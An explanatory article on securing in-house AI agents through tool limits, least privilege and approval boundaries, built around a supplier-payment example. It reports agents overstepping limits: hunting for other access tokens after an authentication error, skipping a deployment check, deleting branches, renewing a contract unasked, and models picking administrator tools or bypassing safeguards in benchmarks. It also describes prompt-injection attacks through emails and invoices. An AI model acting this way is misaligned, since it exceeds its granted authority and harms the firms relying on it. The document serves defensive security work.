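# Configuring in-house AI agents: tool limits, action boundaries and the separation of orchestrator from specialist agents

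## In-house agents, their tools and the ways they go wrong

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop: it chooses a tool, receives the result, and continues until a task is done. A tool is a function the agent can call, such as a database query, an email send or a shell command. Organisations build in-house agents to work with their own data and systems, for example to look up a customer, correct a record or pay a bill. The developers who configure an agent decide which tools it can call, which actions it can complete alone, and whose authority it uses. Many also divide the work among several agents and treat the division as a security boundary. Whether these choices limit harm depends on how the loop works.

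### The agent loop

The harness is the software around the model that supplies it with instructions and context and carries out its tool calls. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the harness of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness first assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of tool definitions, a description of the working environment and the user's request. The model then produces either a final answer or a request for a tool call. If it requests a call, the harness executes it, appends the output to the prompt and runs the model again. The cycle ends when the model produces a message for the user instead of another call. One user request can set off hundreds of calls.

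A tool definition is a short piece of structured text. The definition of the Codex shell tool, which runs commands on the user's machine, contains a name, a one-line description and the parameters the model can fill in, including the command, the working directory and a time limit. To read a file, the model outputs the tool's name and a suitable command. The harness runs the command and adds the file's contents to the context, labelled with the number of the call. Because the model only produces text and the harness carries out any actions it requests, a developer can place a check between a request and its execution.

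The result of a tool call also matters for security. Anything the tool returns, such as a file, a web page or a stranger's email, enters the same context as the developer's instructions and can influence which tool the agent chooses next.

Tools often come from outside the harness, usually through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024 to link AI applications with external systems (Granados, 2026, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*). An MCP server is a program that offers a list of tools; the harness shows the list to the model and forwards the model's calls to the server. When the MCP project released a new specification in July, it reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Under that specification, each call is a self-contained request with the tool's name in a header, so a gateway between agent and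 server can allow or refuse a tool by name without opening the body of the message, but it must still open the body to check the arguments.

The harness's protections do not extend to tools added this way. Codex runs its own shell tool in a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits which files and network addresses a program can reach. Tools from MCP servers are outside that sandbox and, according to Bolin, have to enforce their own guardrails.

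An agent can also pass work to another agent. An orchestrator agent divides a task, assigns the parts to other agents and combines their results. A specialist agent handles one kind of subtask and has the tools for it. Delegation works much like a tool call. The orchestrator writes out a task, the harness starts a second loop with its own context, and the specialist's answer comes back as a result. Inside that second loop, the orchestrator's text appears where a user's request normally would. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic's account of permission checks in its coding agent, points out that delegated tasks therefore look fully authorised, even if no user asked for them.

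Role separation means giving agents different tools, data and credentials so that none can complete a harmful sequence of actions alone. Dividing work between an orchestrator and specialists does not achieve this if they share every credential, because the division then does not restrict what any of them can do.

### What the developer controls and what the provider controls

Most in-house agents use a model that another company trains and hosts. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security managers published in August, distinguishes two arrangements. With an enterprise-managed agent, the organisation manages the credentials and access rules and runs the agent in infrastructure it controls. The model provider runs the model and processes whatever data the organisation sends. With a platform-managed agent, the provider also operates the harness and takes on much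 of the responsibility for infrastructure, service security and keeping customers isolated from one another.

In both cases, the organisation must still decide who may start the agent, which data and applications the agent may access, what authority it has and when someone must approve an action. If the platform stores credentials, the provider has to protect them, but the organisation has to choose how much access they give and test that the restriction works. Some arrangements are mixed, and OpenAI says that a connector the customer runs on its own network remains the customer's responsibility even if an agent hosted elsewhere initiates the request.

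The arrangement also affects where the evidence is kept after something goes wrong. ChatGPT's workspace agents seem a fair example of the platform-managed kind. OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* lists the data associated with them, including agent definitions, prompts, schedules, metadata on runs and connector calls, and records of memory use. An organisation that runs its own harness has to produce the equivalent records itself.

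OpenAI's guide holds the person or organisation deploying an agent responsible for the outcome. OpenAI sells models and agent platforms, so it has an interest in how responsibility is divided. Still, the division matches what each party can control fairly closely. An organisation that rents a model cannot change its training, but it can change the tools, the credentials and the systems that receive the calls. With an enterprise-managed agent, it can also change the harness.

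### Three causes of an unwanted action

An agent may make an honest mistake and take an action its user did not want because it misjudges what the action will affect. It may take a shared resource for a test copy, for example, or someone else's branch of code for its own. Anthropic separates such errors from what it calls overeager behaviour, in which the agent understands the goal but goes beyond the given task to pursue it. In one case from Anthropic's internal incident log, an agent met an authentication error and, instead of asking for permission, searched configuration files and environment variables for other access tokens. In another, a check failed before a software deployment, and the agent tried again with an option that skipped the check.

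Error and overreach are not clearly distinct. Anthropic attributes an agent's deletion of remote code branches to overeagerness, although the agent had also misinterpreted its instruction.

In a hypothetical accounting case from OpenAI, an invoice agent finds that a subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that invoice processing can continue. The vendor and the amount may both be permissible, but renewal means signing a contract, which was not part of the task. An employee would recognise the new commitment and escalate it, while conventional software would stop because the action falls outside its rules. The agent may instead infer that renewal serves the task and pay for it.

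An agent can also go wrong when someone manipulates it through untrusted content, which is text or data that someone other than the authorised user or developer could have written. Most incoming mail and most of the web fall into this category. Prompt injection means instructions placed in content that an agent reads and then follows. The agent may work as well as it usually does, but on behalf of someone who isn't authorised to direct it.

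*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) argues that agents often have to take direction from what they read, which makes prompt injection harder to prevent. A tool's documentation, for example, has to change an agent's behaviour so that the agent can learn to use the tool. An agent summarising one entry in a bug tracker may find that it depends on another entry and sensibly summarise both. The paper distinguishes such changes from attacks by their scope and by the source of the text that prompted them. It compares the problem with that of web browsers, which constantly load third-party code but usually know which address a script came from and can confine it accordingly. Agents have poor information about the source of an instruction, and training a model to rank some sources above others gives protection that is, in the paper's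 words, "probabilistic at best".

Anthropic also lists a misaligned model pursuing its own goal as a possible cause, but said when it described the system that it had not seen this in practice. In every case the harm comes from an action, so blocking the action works regardless of the cause. The cause matters more for detection, because a filter on incoming text may catch an injection but can't catch an agent that oversteps on its own initiative.

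### Instructions and enforced limits

A developer can write in the prompt that an agent must not send customer records outside the company. This instruction becomes part of the model's input and usually has the desired effect, but the agent is still able to send the records. The developer can instead give the agent no tool that sends data, or set the mail server to reject messages to outside addresses. If the developer has built these restrictions correctly and left no other route open, they hold whatever the model outputs.

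The Codex harness gives the model a message that describes the sandbox and lists the folders the agent may write to. It also runs the shell tool inside that sandbox. The message saves the agent from wasting effort on commands that will fail, and the sandbox still applies if the model disregards the message.

Christodorescu and colleagues explain why this is a difference in kind. Security engineers try to base a system's guarantees on a small set of predictable components, called the trusted computing base. If a rule exists only in a model's training or prompt, the model becomes part of that base, and the probability that the rule holds then depends on the input. A check that refuses 99% of improper requests is poor protection against an attacker who can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, the probability of at least one success in a hundred attempts would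 be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Real attempts are not independent, and an attacker who learns from failures may do better.

Using a second model as the check does not remove the difficulty. Claude Code's auto mode, in which a classifier replaces many of the user's approvals, let through 17% of 52 overeager actions that Anthropic had collected from real sessions, or about nine of them. The sample is small, but in most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger and wrongly classed the action as having the user's consent. Willison (2026) reported in August, in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, that Anthropic was making the mode standard for new sessions in most of its plans. That may well be an improvement for users who had switched off permission prompts, but Anthropic does not offer the mode as a replacement for careful human review on high-stakes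 infrastructure.

OpenAI's guide similarly distinguishes enforced controls from advisory checks. A review model can flag ambiguous cases and recommend escalation, but it should never be the only protection against anything that must not happen automatically. The guide also calls prompt instructions alone "a weak defense."

A tool-use limit is an enforced rule on which tools an agent can call, when, and with which arguments. An action boundary is an enforced point beyond which an agent cannot complete an effect without a further, independent decision, such as a person's approval. Experiments on these controls commonly report both attack success rate and task utility. Attack success rate is the share of attempted attacks that produce the attacker's intended effect. Task utility is the share of legitimate tasks that the system still completes with its limits in force, and it is needed because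 an agent that does nothing would score best on attack success rate alone.

Enforcement in code also has weaknesses. An agent can use a shell with unrestricted network access to get around a careful rule on the email tool. A more basic problem is that code enforces the rule someone wrote, and the right rule may depend on the task. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a request to comment on one numbered issue in a code repository. The proper policy would let the agent open that issue and write in its comment box, and do nothing else there. Nobody could have written this policy before the request arrived, and a follow-up request would change it. In OpenAI's subscription example, a limit on vendors and amounts would have worked as written and still allowed the payment.

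### Least privilege and the confused deputy

The policy for the single comment applies least privilege, the principle that each component gets only the access its task requires. Computer scientists had formulated it by the mid-1970s. Mail servers are a standard example. On Unix machines, the mail program long ran with full administrator rights, so an intruder who found a flaw in it gained control of the whole computer. If the program had had access only to the mail system, the same flaw would have exposed only the mail. Least privilege limits the damage a failure can do without making the component more reliable, so it suits components whose reliability nobody can prove.

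A component with modest privileges can still misuse them on behalf of someone else. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Hardy described a case from his time at the computing company Tymshare. Users could run a compiler, a program that translates source code, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also recorded usage statistics in a file in its own directory, and the operators had given it permission to write there. The company's billing file was in the same directory. A user gave the billing file's name as the destination for debugging output, the operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the output overwrote the billing information.

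The compiler's code was correct when its programmers wrote it. In Hardy's analysis, the problem arose because the program ran with authority from both the user who started it and the operators who had installed it, and could not indicate which authority it was using for a given file. A confused deputy is a component that has legitimate authority and is led to use it by someone who lacks that authority.

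Least privilege alone would have solved only part of the problem. If the operators had restricted the compiler to its statistics file, the billing records would have survived, but a user could still have destroyed the statistics file by naming it. Hardy preferred to use capabilities, tokens that both identify a file and authorise the holder to write to it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the debugging output, the operators would give it one for the statistics, and the compiler would use each for its own purpose. An agent that reads a supplier's email while holding its employer's credentials is in much the same position as the compiler, but is harder to protect because it may take instructions from the email as well as file names.

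A company might pay its suppliers through four agents. A reader agent opens incoming mail and extracts the supplier, amount and bank details from each invoice. A matcher compares these with purchase orders and the company's vendor records. A payer submits payments to the bank. An orchestrator receives the request from the accounts staff, assigns work to the other three and combines their results. Anyone who knows the address can write to the mailbox, so the reader agent takes in untrusted content. Only the payer holds a credential that can move money. It acts under delegated authority, which is permission that a person or agent gives another agent for a stated task, in this case paying approved invoices. If the agents' tools and credentials are separate, a fraudulent email with new bank details can cause a payment only if those details pass from the reader agent to the payer, directly or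 through the other agents.

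## Limiting which tools an agent can call

The invoice reader in the supplier-payment example has to open messages in one mailbox and pass on a few fields from each invoice. An ordinary mail tool would also let it send, forward and delete messages. A developer can block those extra actions at several points between the model's request and the mail server.

### Levels of limit

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) defines least privilege at five levels. The tool inventory determines which tools the model can see. Invocation limits allow a tool only when the current step needs it. The reader agent, for example, needs the mail tool while it collects invoices but not while it submits the extracted fields. Argument limits restrict the values in a call, such as the mailbox, the recipient or the payment amount. Data limits restrict how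 much of the result returns to the model, so a search of the vendor records might give the matcher a supplier's bank details but not the tax number. Delegation limits keep a sub-agent from receiving more authority than its part of the task requires.

Some systems limit only which tools an agent can call. Surapani and colleagues describe this as a recurring weakness of agent systems, because the agent can still do everything each permitted tool allows and nothing checks whether the arguments are safe. They also criticise approving a broad tool or account before work starts, when nobody knows which calls the agent will make. Logging the calls helps a later investigation but cannot reverse a payment the agent has already made.

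The permission systems of the large cloud providers can partly limit which tools an agent calls. Amazon's Bedrock, for instance, lets a customer restrict an agent to certain groups of actions. But the agent's credential doesn't record which task justifies a call, as Surapani and colleagues point out, so the service can't distinguish a payment for an approved invoice from any other payment the agent can make.

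Not all developers seem to limit which tools their agents can call. *The Perils of Agency* (2026), an interview study of how developers deal with the risks of agents, found that 8 of 35 participants limited which tools their agents could reach and how the agents could use them. Nine controlled access to data and tools. One participant had gone further and replaced an adaptive agent with a predefined workflow. These counts reflect only what participants described in interviews, so they are a poor estimate of how common each practice is across the industry.

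### A default-deny policy for the invoice reader

An allowlist names the calls an agent may make. Under a default-deny policy, the harness refuses every call that no rule on the list allows, so a tool that the developer forgot about stays closed. A short policy for the invoice reader might look like this:

```
agent: invoice_reader
default: refuse

allow read_message
    when    mailbox = "invoices"
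    and     message_id in task.messages
    return  sender, date, text (at most 20,000 characters)

allow submit_invoice
    when    message_id in task.messages
    and     fields are among: supplier, invoice_no, amount,
                              currency, bank_account
    return  "accepted" or "rejected"

on each call (tool, arguments):
    for each rule that names the tool:
        if the arguments meet all its conditions:
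            run the call
            cut the result down to the rule's "return" line
            stop
    refuse, and give the agent the reason
```

The harness fills `task.messages` from the mail server's list of new messages when the task starts. Nothing written inside a message can change that list.

Suppose the task covers messages 311 to 318, and the model outputs a call to read message 314 in the invoices mailbox. One rule covers that tool. The call matches the mailbox in the rule, and 314 is on the list of permitted messages, so the harness fetches the message, cuts it to the permitted fields and length, and adds it to the context.

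Suppose message 314 then leads the model to request a message from the payroll mailbox. The same rule names the tool, but the request doesn't meet the rule's first condition. No other rule applies, so the harness rejects the request without sending it to the mail server. A request to forward the message would fail sooner, because no rule names a forwarding tool and the harness need not show the model one.

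The policy can also block legitimate work. Message 316 might refer to bank details in an email the supplier sent in March. The reader has a good reason to open that email, but it isn't on the list, so the harness blocks the call. This is a false denial, the refusal of a call that a legitimate task needs. Surapani and colleagues argue that developers should measure false denials, delay and the burden on users as well as prevented attacks. Here the developer could let the reader open older messages from the invoices mailbox at little extra risk. In other cases the risk could be greater, because a rule loosened for one task is loosened for all the others.

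This policy would let through a fraudulent invoice with a criminal's bank details. The reader agent is meant to read messages and submit their fields, and a tool limit doesn't check whether the contents are true. Calls that are harmless individually can also be dangerous in combination.

### Fixed rules and rules for each task

A fixed list of tools suits the invoice reader, which does only one job. A general office assistant is harder to restrict because some requests require it to send email and others only to read it. In *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (2025), Zhang, Su and colleagues argue that fixed, hand-written policies soon become outdated because an agent's plan changes as it learns new facts.

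The easiest alternative is to have a model pick the tools for a task in advance and remove the rest. In *Progent*, Shi, He and colleagues (2025) compared such a filter with their own system, which also sets rules for the tools' arguments. The filter let more attacks through and caused more legitimate tasks to fail. It could only remove a tool or allow it with any argument.

Progent checks each call an agent makes to its tools. Its policies are sets of rules that allow or forbid a tool when the call's arguments meet stated conditions. Progent applies the forbidding rules first and blocks any call that matches no rule. A language model writes the initial policy from the user's request, before the agent has read anything else. The model can propose changes as the agent works.

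Progent compares the old and new policies to decide whether a change is safe to apply automatically. A change is a narrowing if the new policy allows no call that the old one refused. Any other change is an expansion. Testing examples can't prove that a change is a narrowing, because a call's arguments can take an unlimited number of values. Progent therefore uses an SMT solver, a program that searches for values that make a logical formula true, to look for a call that the new policy allows but the old one refuses. Expansions need approval and narrowings apply at once, so the agent's permissions can only shrink between approvals.

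In an example from the paper, a user asks the agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice. The initial policy allows the agent only to search for that email. The email asks for a summary of the user's recent emails, sent to the user on Slack, a workplace messaging service, so the policy has to expand. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the policy narrows to allow messages only to that user. One of the recent emails contains an injected instruction to send the inbox to a stranger. Even if this instruction fools the model that maintains the policy, allowing the agent to send email would expand the policy, and the approver can refuse the expansion.

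Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a public benchmark of banking, travel, messaging and office tasks with injected instructions. With an agent using a 2024 version of GPT-4o, 39.9% of the AgentDojo attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On a second benchmark, ASB, Progent cut the rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. They report that the agent completed about as many legitimate tasks as before on both. With Claude Sonnet 4, which resists more attacks unaided, the AgentDojo rate fell from 6.8% to 0.5%. The researchers left out two AgentDojo attacks that steer the agent towards a different but legitimate hotel, because Progent isn't meant to stop attacks that use only the powers the task requires.

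In the main experiments, Progent approved every expansion automatically to imitate a careless user, so the solver's distinction between narrowing and expansion had no effect on the 1.0% attack rate. That result came from the policy model's judgement about what each task needed. The initial policy alone brought the rate down to 2.5%, though the agent completed fewer tasks than it did with a policy that could expand. Refusing every expansion gave the lowest attack rate of the automatic settings. With a person reviewing the initial policy and each expansion, the rate was zero, but the researchers assumed a reviewer who would never give unrestricted access to a sensitive tool. Only 6% of changes were expansions, which suggests that such reviews need not be frequent.

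### Hiding tools until a step needs them

Progent allows or blocks a tool call after the model has requested it. Other systems, such as AgenTRIM (Betser and colleagues, 2026), change which tools the model can see at each step. According to Surapani and colleagues, AgenTRIM first reconstructs and verifies each tool's interface offline, then filters the available tools at every step and validates calls while the agent runs. The offline work matters because a filter that relies on a wrong description of a tool will expose that tool at the wrong time.

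In *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, Iyer and Babu (2026) propose risk-aware causal gating, which shows the agent a risky tool only when it is the next useful step and a trusted source has authorised it. The developer writes a contract for each tool that lists the facts it needs, the facts it produces, its risk level and the facts that count as authorisation. Sending an email, for example, is high-risk and requires that somebody has confirmed the recipient.

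At each step the method searches for the sequence of tools with the lowest score that leads to the user's goal:

score = Σ cost + λ Σ risk

Risk is 0 for a low-risk tool, 1 for medium and 4 for high. The developer sets λ, which determines how long a detour the search will take to avoid a dangerous tool. The harness then shows the model the next tools on the chosen path, except risky tools that lack authorisation. If none remain, it shows the lowest-risk tool that could supply the authorisation, such as a confirmation step. If there is no such tool, the agent stops and asks for outside help.

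Iyer and Babu built a benchmark with 100 simulated tools and 182 tasks. They tested it with a program that always obeys an injected instruction if it can see the tool the instruction requires. Of the tasks that needed an authorised risky action, "wrongly blocked" in the table is the share that failed because the agent never saw the tool.

| What the agent can see | Attack success | Tasks completed | Wrongly blocked |
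|---|---|---|---|
| All tools | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Ten best keyword matches | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Tools whose inputs are ready | 75% | 100% | 0% |
| Next useful tool, ignoring risk | 25% | 100% | 0% |
| Risk-aware gating, λ = 0.5 | 0% | 89% | 50% |
| Risk-aware gating, λ = 2 | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The row for λ = 0.5 shows the effect of setting the penalty too low. Twenty tasks offered a dangerous shortcut. With the low penalty, the search chose the shortcut, the gate withheld the tool, and the task ended there. At λ = 2, the search took the longer route through authorisation. The pattern was the same when seven hosted language models replaced the obedient program. Attacks fell from 25% to zero, and the models still completed every task that needed authorisation. The gate increased average token use by about 17%.

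The zeros follow almost directly from the design, since an agent can't call a tool that the harness won't accept. The 25% also reflects the benchmark, in which 20 of the 80 attacked tasks contained the shortcut. In the more informative test, injected text could write the authorisation fact itself, and the attack success rate went back to 25%. Some of the benchmark's authorisations also look too easy to obtain. Reading an email can confirm the recipient of a reply, and reading a file approves its deletion. Iyer and Babu assume that such facts come from verified metadata, but in the invoice mailbox a fraudster may control the sender's address. They have not yet tried the method on a benchmark written by someone else.

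### Who writes the policy

Writing the rules, contracts and risk levels by hand takes effort and invites mistakes. According to *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026), policy controls require a comprehensive definition of what each agent may do, and an error can open a vulnerability or break a working function. Shi and colleagues found that hand-written rules could reduce the attack rate on ASB to zero, compared with 3.9% under the model's policies. Most of the attacks that got past the model's policies used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools. A developer who knows which tools to trust has information that the policy model lacks.

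If a model writes the policy, an ambiguous request can lead to more privileges than necessary, as Shi and colleagues acknowledge. "Tidy up the supplier records" might mean correcting addresses or deleting duplicates. A model that assumes the broader meaning will allow deletion from the start, and the solver won't detect the mistake because it compares each new policy with the previous one, not with what the user meant. Surapani and colleagues see a similar problem in PAuth, a system that derives permissions from parts of a written request, because a manipulated request can call for more than the task needs.

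Progent assumes that the user's request can be trusted. This is reasonable when an employee types the request into a chat window, but less so when a specialist agent receives it from another agent. In the supplier example, the payer gets its request from the orchestrator, which has already read text from the invoice reader. If a model derived the payer's policy from that request, a fraudulent email could influence the initial policy, and the attacker would not need to get the policy expanded later.

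Untrusted content can also affect later changes to the policy. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticises Progent because hostile text in a tool's result may cause an update to relax the policy. The criticism appears to concern an earlier version. In the current one, the policy model decides whether an update might be necessary before it sees the result, and the solver then identifies any expansion. Shi and colleagues also tried three attacks on the update process, with every expansion approved, and the attack success rate rose only marginally. They chose the attacks themselves, so a determined attacker might do better.

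Zhang and colleagues want to automate the policy by repeatedly adjusting it according to how well it protects data and completes tasks, while keeping a separate set of fixed rules that this learning cannot alter. Progent similarly lets an organisation's own prohibitions override whatever the model writes for a task. This division seems sensible for in-house agents, because people who know the business can write down the few things that must never happen, and a model can narrow the remaining permissions for each task. A developer may not need the model at all for a pipeline as regular as invoice processing.

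### General-purpose tools

All these rules depend on being able to tell from a call's arguments what it will do. That is possible for a tool that reads one message from a named mailbox, but not for a shell, which can run any program on the machine.

A rule that stops an agent's file-reading tool from opening the payroll folder doesn't protect the folder if the agent also has a shell, because almost any program started from the shell can open files. Even when no one is attacking the agent, a script that searches the whole disk for a supplier's name will read the payroll files too.

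Restricting shell commands by their text is a weak safeguard because each command is itself a program, and there are many ways to write a program that opens a given file. No general procedure can determine everything an arbitrary program will do from its text. The developer can allow only a few exact commands, which amounts to replacing the shell with several narrow tools. One participant in *The Perils of Agency* described a similar choice of very specific tools that left little ambiguity about what each could do. If the developer allows a wider range of commands, the limit has to be enforced where those commands take effect.

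The operating system can enforce limits on which files an agent reads. For example, the developer can run the shell under a separate user account that has no permission to read the payroll folder, which blocks any program run under that account from reading it. Running the shell in an isolated environment that doesn't contain the folder has the same effect. For data leaving the machine, a network filter can block connections to any address that isn't on a list. Similarly, if a tool accepts free-form database queries, giving its database account read access to only two tables is safer than searching each query for forbidden words.

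These limits are robust but coarse. An operating system can check which account is opening a file, but not whether the current task requires it. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* notes that a sandbox limits the damage and keeps an agent away from production systems and credentials, but may block legitimate operations and cannot by itself prevent prompt injection. An agent can still misuse anything inside its sandbox. It can also leak data through a permitted network address if outsiders can read what it uploads there. Developers therefore also need argument rules, at least for actions that are right in one task and wrong in another.

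A check must also be placed where the tool calls will pass through it. Progent can run as a proxy between an agent and its MCP servers, so the developer doesn't have to change the agent's code. However, the proxy doesn't see calls to the agent's built-in tools, such as the shell in a coding agent like Codex. Progent can cover those tools if the developer adds it to the agent's own code. The MCP servers need limits too. According to Surapani and colleagues, Bühler and others found that these servers often run with broad access to the host machine, and proposed enforcing a policy around the server without modifying it.

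### Agents that choose more power than they need

An agent still chooses among the tools it is allowed to call. To change an employee's manager, for example, it may be able to use either a form that changes one employee's manager at a time or a tool that writes directly to the personnel database. A mistake with the database tool could affect far more people.

*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) introduces ToolPrivBench, a benchmark that tests whether agents choose high-privilege tools when ordinary ones are enough. Each of its 544 simulated scenarios offers three ordinary tools and three with higher privileges. Two language models and then human reviewers checked that each tool could complete the task alone. The ordinary tools return temporary errors, such as a lost connection, to test whether the agent keeps trying them or switches to a high-privilege one. The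 main measure is the share of scenarios in which an agent uses a high-privilege tool within five turns, before it has tried all the ordinary ones.

Six of the eleven models chose a high-privilege tool in more than 30% of scenarios. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, did so in 64.9%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. Errors made this choice much more common. GPT-5.2 chose a high-privilege tool immediately in only 5 scenarios, but did so in 13 after trying one ordinary tool and in 35 after trying two. Models were most likely to use administrator powers or bypass a safeguard, and least likely to act on more users or systems than the task involved.

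Ordinary safety training can teach an agent to refuse harmful requests without teaching it to avoid using powerful tools unnecessarily on legitimate tasks. Yang and colleagues applied this kind of training to two small models. On a separate test of harmful behaviour, the score of one model, Qwen2.5-7B, fell from 41.9% to 6.7%, but its unnecessary use of powerful tools rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. The other model's unnecessary use of powerful tools fell only slightly.

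Training models specifically to choose tools carefully worked better. The researchers showed models examples of careful tool selection, then rewarded them for finishing simulated tasks with ordinary tools. The rate for Qwen3-8B fell from 64.9% to 27.0%, with little loss on tests of general ability. Organisations that rent a model usually can't retrain it this way, so a remedy that doesn't require retraining would be more useful to them.

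*Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues, 2026) tested two such remedies on the same scenarios with eight models. One was an instruction to use the least powerful tool and retry at the same level after an error. The other was a label on each tool giving its class (read, write or administer) and a privilege cost from 1 to 10. The table gives results for the five larger models. "Early use" means using a high-privilege tool before trying all the ordinary ones, and "safe completion" means finishing the task without any high-privilege tool.

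| Model | Early use, no help | Labels | Instruction | Both | Safe completion, no help | Safe completion, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 38.4% | 19.1% | 9.9% | 2.9% | 18.8% | 51.1% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 18.6% | 5.7% | 5.0% | 0.9% | 3.9% | 30.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 18.0% | 5.5% | 3.9% | 1.7% | 5.5% | 30.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.7% | 2.4% | 1.5% | 0.0% | 50.9% | 65.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.5% | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.9% | 11.9% | 20.0% |

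The drop in early use overstates the benefit of the labels. With labels alone, Qwen3.5-397B often tried each ordinary tool once, received three errors and then used a powerful tool. Its early use of powerful tools fell by 19.3 percentage points, but its use of them after trying all three ordinary tools rose by 15.1 points. Every ordinary tool would have worked on a second attempt. The instruction, which tells the agent to retry, did more to prevent escalation. Adding labels to it usually helped further, but GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed more tasks safely with the instruction alone.

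The content of the labels seems to matter. When the researchers added an irrelevant note about response times in the same format, early use did not fall for any model, and it rose to 30.7% for DeepSeek-v3.2. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a low rate of early use because it usually tried each ordinary tool once, then stopped and reported the errors, so it completed only 19.9% of tasks without help. Labels reduced early use by Llama-3.1-8B but also cut its task completion from 82.0% to 45.2%. With labels, it called a nonexistent tool in 296 of the 544 scenarios, up from 96 without them, and each such call ended the run.

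Both studies used simulated tools and deliberately frequent errors, so these rates don't predict how often an agent will overreach in ordinary work. But when Parkinson and colleagues removed the errors, Qwen3-8B used a high-privilege tool in 8.1% of scenarios, compared with 70.4% when errors occurred. This suggests that a harness that retries temporary failures itself would remove many occasions for escalation. If an ordinary tool is enough for an agent's work, the developer can also withhold the powerful one instead of relying on the agent not to choose it.

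### When a tool changes after approval

An inventory of an agent's tools can become outdated even if nobody changes the agent's code. A tool server may add a parameter that lets a search tool also edit records. An administrator may give the account behind a tool access to another database. The server's owner may also rewrite a tool's description, which can change the agent's behavior because the model reads it as guidance on when and how to use the tool.

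Surapani and colleagues recommend that organisations reapprove an agent or redefine its limits when it gains a tool, when a tool's definition changes or when it can delegate to a new sub-agent. The harness can detect some of these changes by storing a copy of each approved definition and blocking the tool if its current definition differs. This check won't detect changes in the behaviour of the tool's server or in the access rights of the account it uses. The organisation has to review those separately, and can reduce the risk by giving each server an account with few rights.

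MCP servers can already attach hints about a tool's effects, but their owners are not obliged to make these accurate. Parkinson and colleagues say privilege labels would have to come from a trusted source. An organisation that uses such labels should probably write its own and check them whenever a tool changes.

Surapani and colleagues suggest recording which tools each agent can call, which data can influence it, which sub-agents it can create and who is accountable for it. In such an inventory, the invoice reader's entry would show that strangers can write to its main source of data. Reviewers would then know to look closely at any proposal to give the agent a tool that sends messages or changes records.

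The agents that most need review may not be in the inventory. Employees can connect an assistant or a script to company systems with a shared key or their own account, and those systems may record only a generic credential. Surapani and colleagues warn that heavy approval procedures encourage these unregistered connections. They recommend making registration easy and issuing narrow credentials as part of it, so that registering an agent takes less effort than avoiding registration.

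## Deciding which actions need a second decision

The payer agent in the supplier example needs a tool that submits payments. It can use this tool to pay an invoice that the accounts staff have approved, or to renew a software subscription and commit the firm to another year's contract. A rule that lets the agent call the tool allows both payments, so the developer also needs an action boundary that holds some payments until a person or a separate program approves or rejects them.

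In an example from OpenAI, an invoice agent tries to renew a subscription. OpenAI recommends limiting the agent's authority to its task and requiring independent approval for a new commitment. A payment service can't determine whether a payment is part of the agent's task, so the developer has to give it a condition it can check. For instance, the service could require each payment to cite an approved entry in the purchasing records, which the agent can read but not edit. Routine invoices would go through because they have such an entry. The service would hold the renewal payment, which has none, and refer it to the accounts staff.

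### What an agent can complete alone

OpenAI's guide uses three terms to compare the risk of agents. The reachable surface is the data and systems an agent can access, the actions it can take and the destinations it can reach. The effective blast radius is the harm that remains possible with the controls in force. The maximum completed effect is the most serious thing an agent can finish without a separate decision by a person or a program.

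Suppose the payer agent's credential lets it send any amount, up to the firm's €2 million balance, to any bank account. These possible payments are its reachable surface. The firm then has its bank accept only payments to the 300 suppliers on record and hold any payment above €5,000 for approval. The blast radius is still considerable, because the agent could overpay many suppliers without approval and the firm would have to ask each of them for the money back.

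To decide where the boundaries should go, a developer can classify each action by whether the firm can undo it, how much value is at stake, where its effect goes and how sensitive the data are. For the supplier example, the result might look like this:

| Action | Can the firm undo it? | Value at stake | Destination | Sensitivity | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare an invoice with its purchase order | Nothing changes | None | Internal | Low | Agent |
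| Correct a supplier's postal address | Yes, from the change log | Low | Internal | Low | Agent |
| Pay an approved invoice | Rarely | Invoice amount | Account on record | Medium | Agent, up to a limit |
| Change a supplier's bank details | The record, but not payments made since | All future payments | Internal | High | Person |
| Renew a subscription | Only on the contract's terms | Full contract | Outside vendor | Low | Person |
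| Email the supplier list to an unknown address | No | Hard to price | Outside | High | Nobody: always refuse |

The most serious entry in a row should determine the treatment, because an average would hide the danger of some actions. A change of bank details, for example, stays inside the firm, and an administrator can reverse it in seconds, but it sends the next payment to whoever owns the new account.

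The same action can also belong to different classes at different times. Before Claude Code discards changes in a repository, its automated reviewer checks whether the repository contains work that isn't saved elsewhere. Before the agent uploads code, the reviewer checks whether the destination is public, private or trusted, according to Anthropic's August announcement about auto mode.

Few actions may need the strictest treatment. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed nearly a million tool calls from customers' agents and estimated that 0.8% were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Claude made these classifications, and almost half the calls came from software engineering, where version control makes many changes easy to undo. A firm whose agents mainly pay bills or write to customers would have a higher share of irreversible calls. The study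 also looked at each call in isolation, so it could not identify harm that builds up over several calls.

### Three cases that strain the classes

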